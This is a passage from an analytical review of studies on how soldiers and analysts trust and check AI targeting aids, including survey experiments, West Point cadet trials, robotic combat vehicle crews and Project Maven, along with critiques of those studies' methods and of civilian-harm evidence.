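People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was correct half the time, as the design implies, it contradicted about half of all first answers. People therefore changed their answer in nearly half of those disagreements, assuming they seldom did so when the adviser agreed.

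Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their model, the rate of switching when the advice came from an AI was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for people with the highest scores. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI are slightly averse to it, people who know a little depend on it too much, and people who know the most come closest to using it appropriately.

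The switching rates alone do not support that conclusion, because the 20% taken as a sign of aversion is close to the 16% taken as a sign of balance. The better evidence is which answers people changed. Among those who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain because few people had high scores; only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

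The results are a poor guide to how trained operators would behave. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser with "extensive testing and training". People who got every practice round right switched to the AI's answer less often (18%) than people who got none right (over 25%).

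### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the comparison group.

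The cadets were also less likely to follow bad advice. Using a model, the researchers estimated that in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are the same kind of error as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

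Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That would suggest widespread distrust, but the number of rounds casts doubt on the figure. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should leave about 260 for the cadets. Their table has 516, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

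Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while the comparison group switched at about the same rate under both descriptions. The descriptions had no connection with how often the advice was correct, so the result shows that cadets paid attention to information about testing. It does not show that they could tell good advice from bad, although Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign of better calibration. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the comparison group.

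Neither survey can show whether an aid makes people miss targets. Each respondent looked at a single aircraft and answered before seeing any advice, so there was nothing to search for and no uncued target.

### Crews with armed robotic vehicles

Real equipment introduces problems that surveys don't capture. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers inside a modified armoured vehicle controlled armed robotic vehicles during live-fire exercises. Four crews operating the robots each completed seven scored engagements, and they reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of the 28. The least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures. It was slow both to identify targets and to destroy them.

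Trust was low despite these scores. The soldiers who drove the robots rated their trust in the systems that showed them their surroundings, such as all-round cameras, at an average of 26 out of 100, and the robots' gunners rated theirs at 51. Drivers rated the robotic vehicle's trustworthiness at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and gunners rated it at 3.5. Crews did many tasks by hand instead of using the automation, so their behaviour was consistent with their ratings, unlike in the laboratory study of Army aviators.

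The crews may not have done so much manually because of undertrust. The equipment was early in development and had technical faults, and the robots had a speed limit when driving themselves. The manual work also makes the crews' scores a poor measure of how well the automation worked. Brewer and colleagues had no comparison group using ordinary vehicles, and the ratings covered vehicles and cameras, not marks on targets. A crew could score zero because it never saw the target or because it fired too late.

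Gunners gave the vehicle's self-driving low ratings although they did not use it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers' opinions may have influenced them. Research on cueing could examine whether opinions about cues also spread within a crew, since one person's story about a false cue could change how everyone uses the system. Most experiments on cues test people alone.

The researchers also looked for signs of trust that do not depend on questionnaires. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) describes a related simulation with West Point cadets that recorded heart rate, skin conductance and speech. In transcripts of four live-fire runs, words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", typically made up about 6–8% of what crews said, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. Four runs are too few to establish a pattern, and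 crews that find more targets have more to say about seeing them.

### What Army programmes have measured since

Army researchers continued to survey soldiers at demonstrations, mock battles and live-fire events. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) outlines questionnaires from events between December 2023 and September 2024. In one, 22 soldiers stated how confident an AI system would have to be before they would act on its report. They answered separately for a person, a vehicle and a four-legged robot, and for different stages of an attack. In a pilot version, 10 soldiers answered the same question under strict and permissive rules for opening fire.

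These questions are useful because the answers approximate a response criterion. Researchers could compare a soldier's stated threshold with the best threshold given how serious an error would be, and then with the soldier's decisions in an exercise. The stated threshold alone may be misleading, since a soldier who asks for 90% confidence in a questionnaire might act on much less under fire.

Another questionnaire asked 88 soldiers for advice to engineers developing autonomous weapons. They most often asked for a weapon that is reliable, simple to use and does not slow the unit down. They also wanted a way to stop it. These design preferences do not measure how well anyone would work with the resulting weapon.

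The small-drone programme that Lafontaine describes is meant to reduce fatigue, improve awareness of the surroundings, and make decisions faster and more accurate. The trials provided evidence only that the drones could work without further human help. The programme's lead called automatic detection "a huge hit" with soldiers. Lafontaine gives no figures for targets found, targets missed or false detections, and no comparison with soldiers watching the drone's video themselves.

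### How analysts came to use Maven

The best-known system in use comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. Its main platform, the Maven Smart System, draws a yellow box around objects it detects in drone or satellite imagery, and a person can then confirm or correct the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands now use the platform.

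Much of the public evidence about how operators responded to Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a journalist who interviewed hundreds of people for a 2026 book on the project. Their recollections are valuable because the programme is secret, but they are not measurements, and many interviewees had helped to build or promote the system.

The first users of Project Maven's software were analysts supporting special forces in Somalia. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson explains that the software examined each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off. If a detector recognised an object in 80% of frames, independently each time, the box around it would vanish about five times a second in video at 30 frames a second. The software also marked far too much. Analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it.

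A Maven contractor who understood the analysts' work then joined them and helped adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an open box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions began to change during a live operation, when the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted.

This account resembles the laboratory findings on trust. Frequent false marks led to disuse. If Dreyfuss and Raux are right about how people judge AI, one success on a difficult target then impressed people more than it should have, since finding one hidden person is little evidence of how many others the software missed. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at this stage.

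Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a more favourable figure of about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. The two figures come from different places, but they may not conflict even if performance was similar. In the earlier scene with 10 targets among 200 decoys, the system marked 80% of the targets, but only 29% of its marks were correct. A programme office and a frustrated analyst could each cite the number that fitted their experience of the same system.

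### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Years later, the concern was that people were accepting marks too readily. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports, from an interview with Manson, that an Army artillery targeter was sceptical at first but came to click "accept" with little idea why the software had marked each object.

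This could be automation bias, but speed alone does not prove it. An experienced targeter may need only a second to recognise an artillery piece in a clear image, and does not have to know why the software marked it. Neither account gives how many marks were wrong or how many of those the officer rejected.

In military tests as of 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts about 84%, Tech Brew reports. Neither figure measures how accurately analysts check Maven's marks. The tests also do not establish what share of the marks in the officer's queue was correct, because test objects may differ from those in an operation and the queue may have contained only the software's most confident detections. If that share was 60%, accepting every mark would have produced four mistakes in every ten decisions.

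There is stronger evidence of faster work. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. CSIS says the Corps' targeting team has about 20 people. It also says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not errors.

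According to GZERO Media, the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after large language models were added. If 20 people each spent 12 hours a day only on checking, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time at 1,000 targets a day and less than 3 minutes at 5,000. Real operations may involve more people, so this calculation shows only how quickly extra capacity could reduce the time for checking each target.

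### Strikes and accidents

Investigations of strikes might reveal errors that don't show up in averages. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, retells a case from Manson's book. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most US surveillance was on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim for harm and never released the results of a second review.

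If the survivor's account is correct, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was to treat it as a threat. Shabibi does not establish how much the mark influenced that judgement. But the case shows why detecting objects that people miss does not necessarily make an operation safer, since the commander might not have attacked the vehicle if nobody had noticed it.

Even the role of the software can be uncertain. Airwars reports that a US official said computer vision had helped to identify the targets of air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, and that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. But Central Command has since said that it "did not know" about the software's role, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Without a record of which marks the analysts saw and accepted, nobody can tell whether a false cue led to the death.

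Casualty totals cannot fill this gap. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, gives Airwars' counts for the two years before and after Maven arrived in Somalia. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79. On these minimum counts, deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. But shortly before Maven arrived, the US government had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which changed the rules for strikes. Shabibi also notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is classified.

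The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 is even weaker evidence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said people were at fault, and describes reviewers working from outdated information. More than 120 days after the strike, the US government had not formally released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). Neither account shows that an analyst accepted a false mark in an image.

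Older accidents have clearer explanations but involved different technology. Horowitz and Kahn describe two from 2003, in which failures in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification of aircraft contributed to three deaths. The crews worked in an organisation that favoured the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite mistake aboard the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, when the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. In all three accidents, the crews were working from radar tracks rather than marked imagery, so they had no picture of the aircraft against which to check the system's identification.
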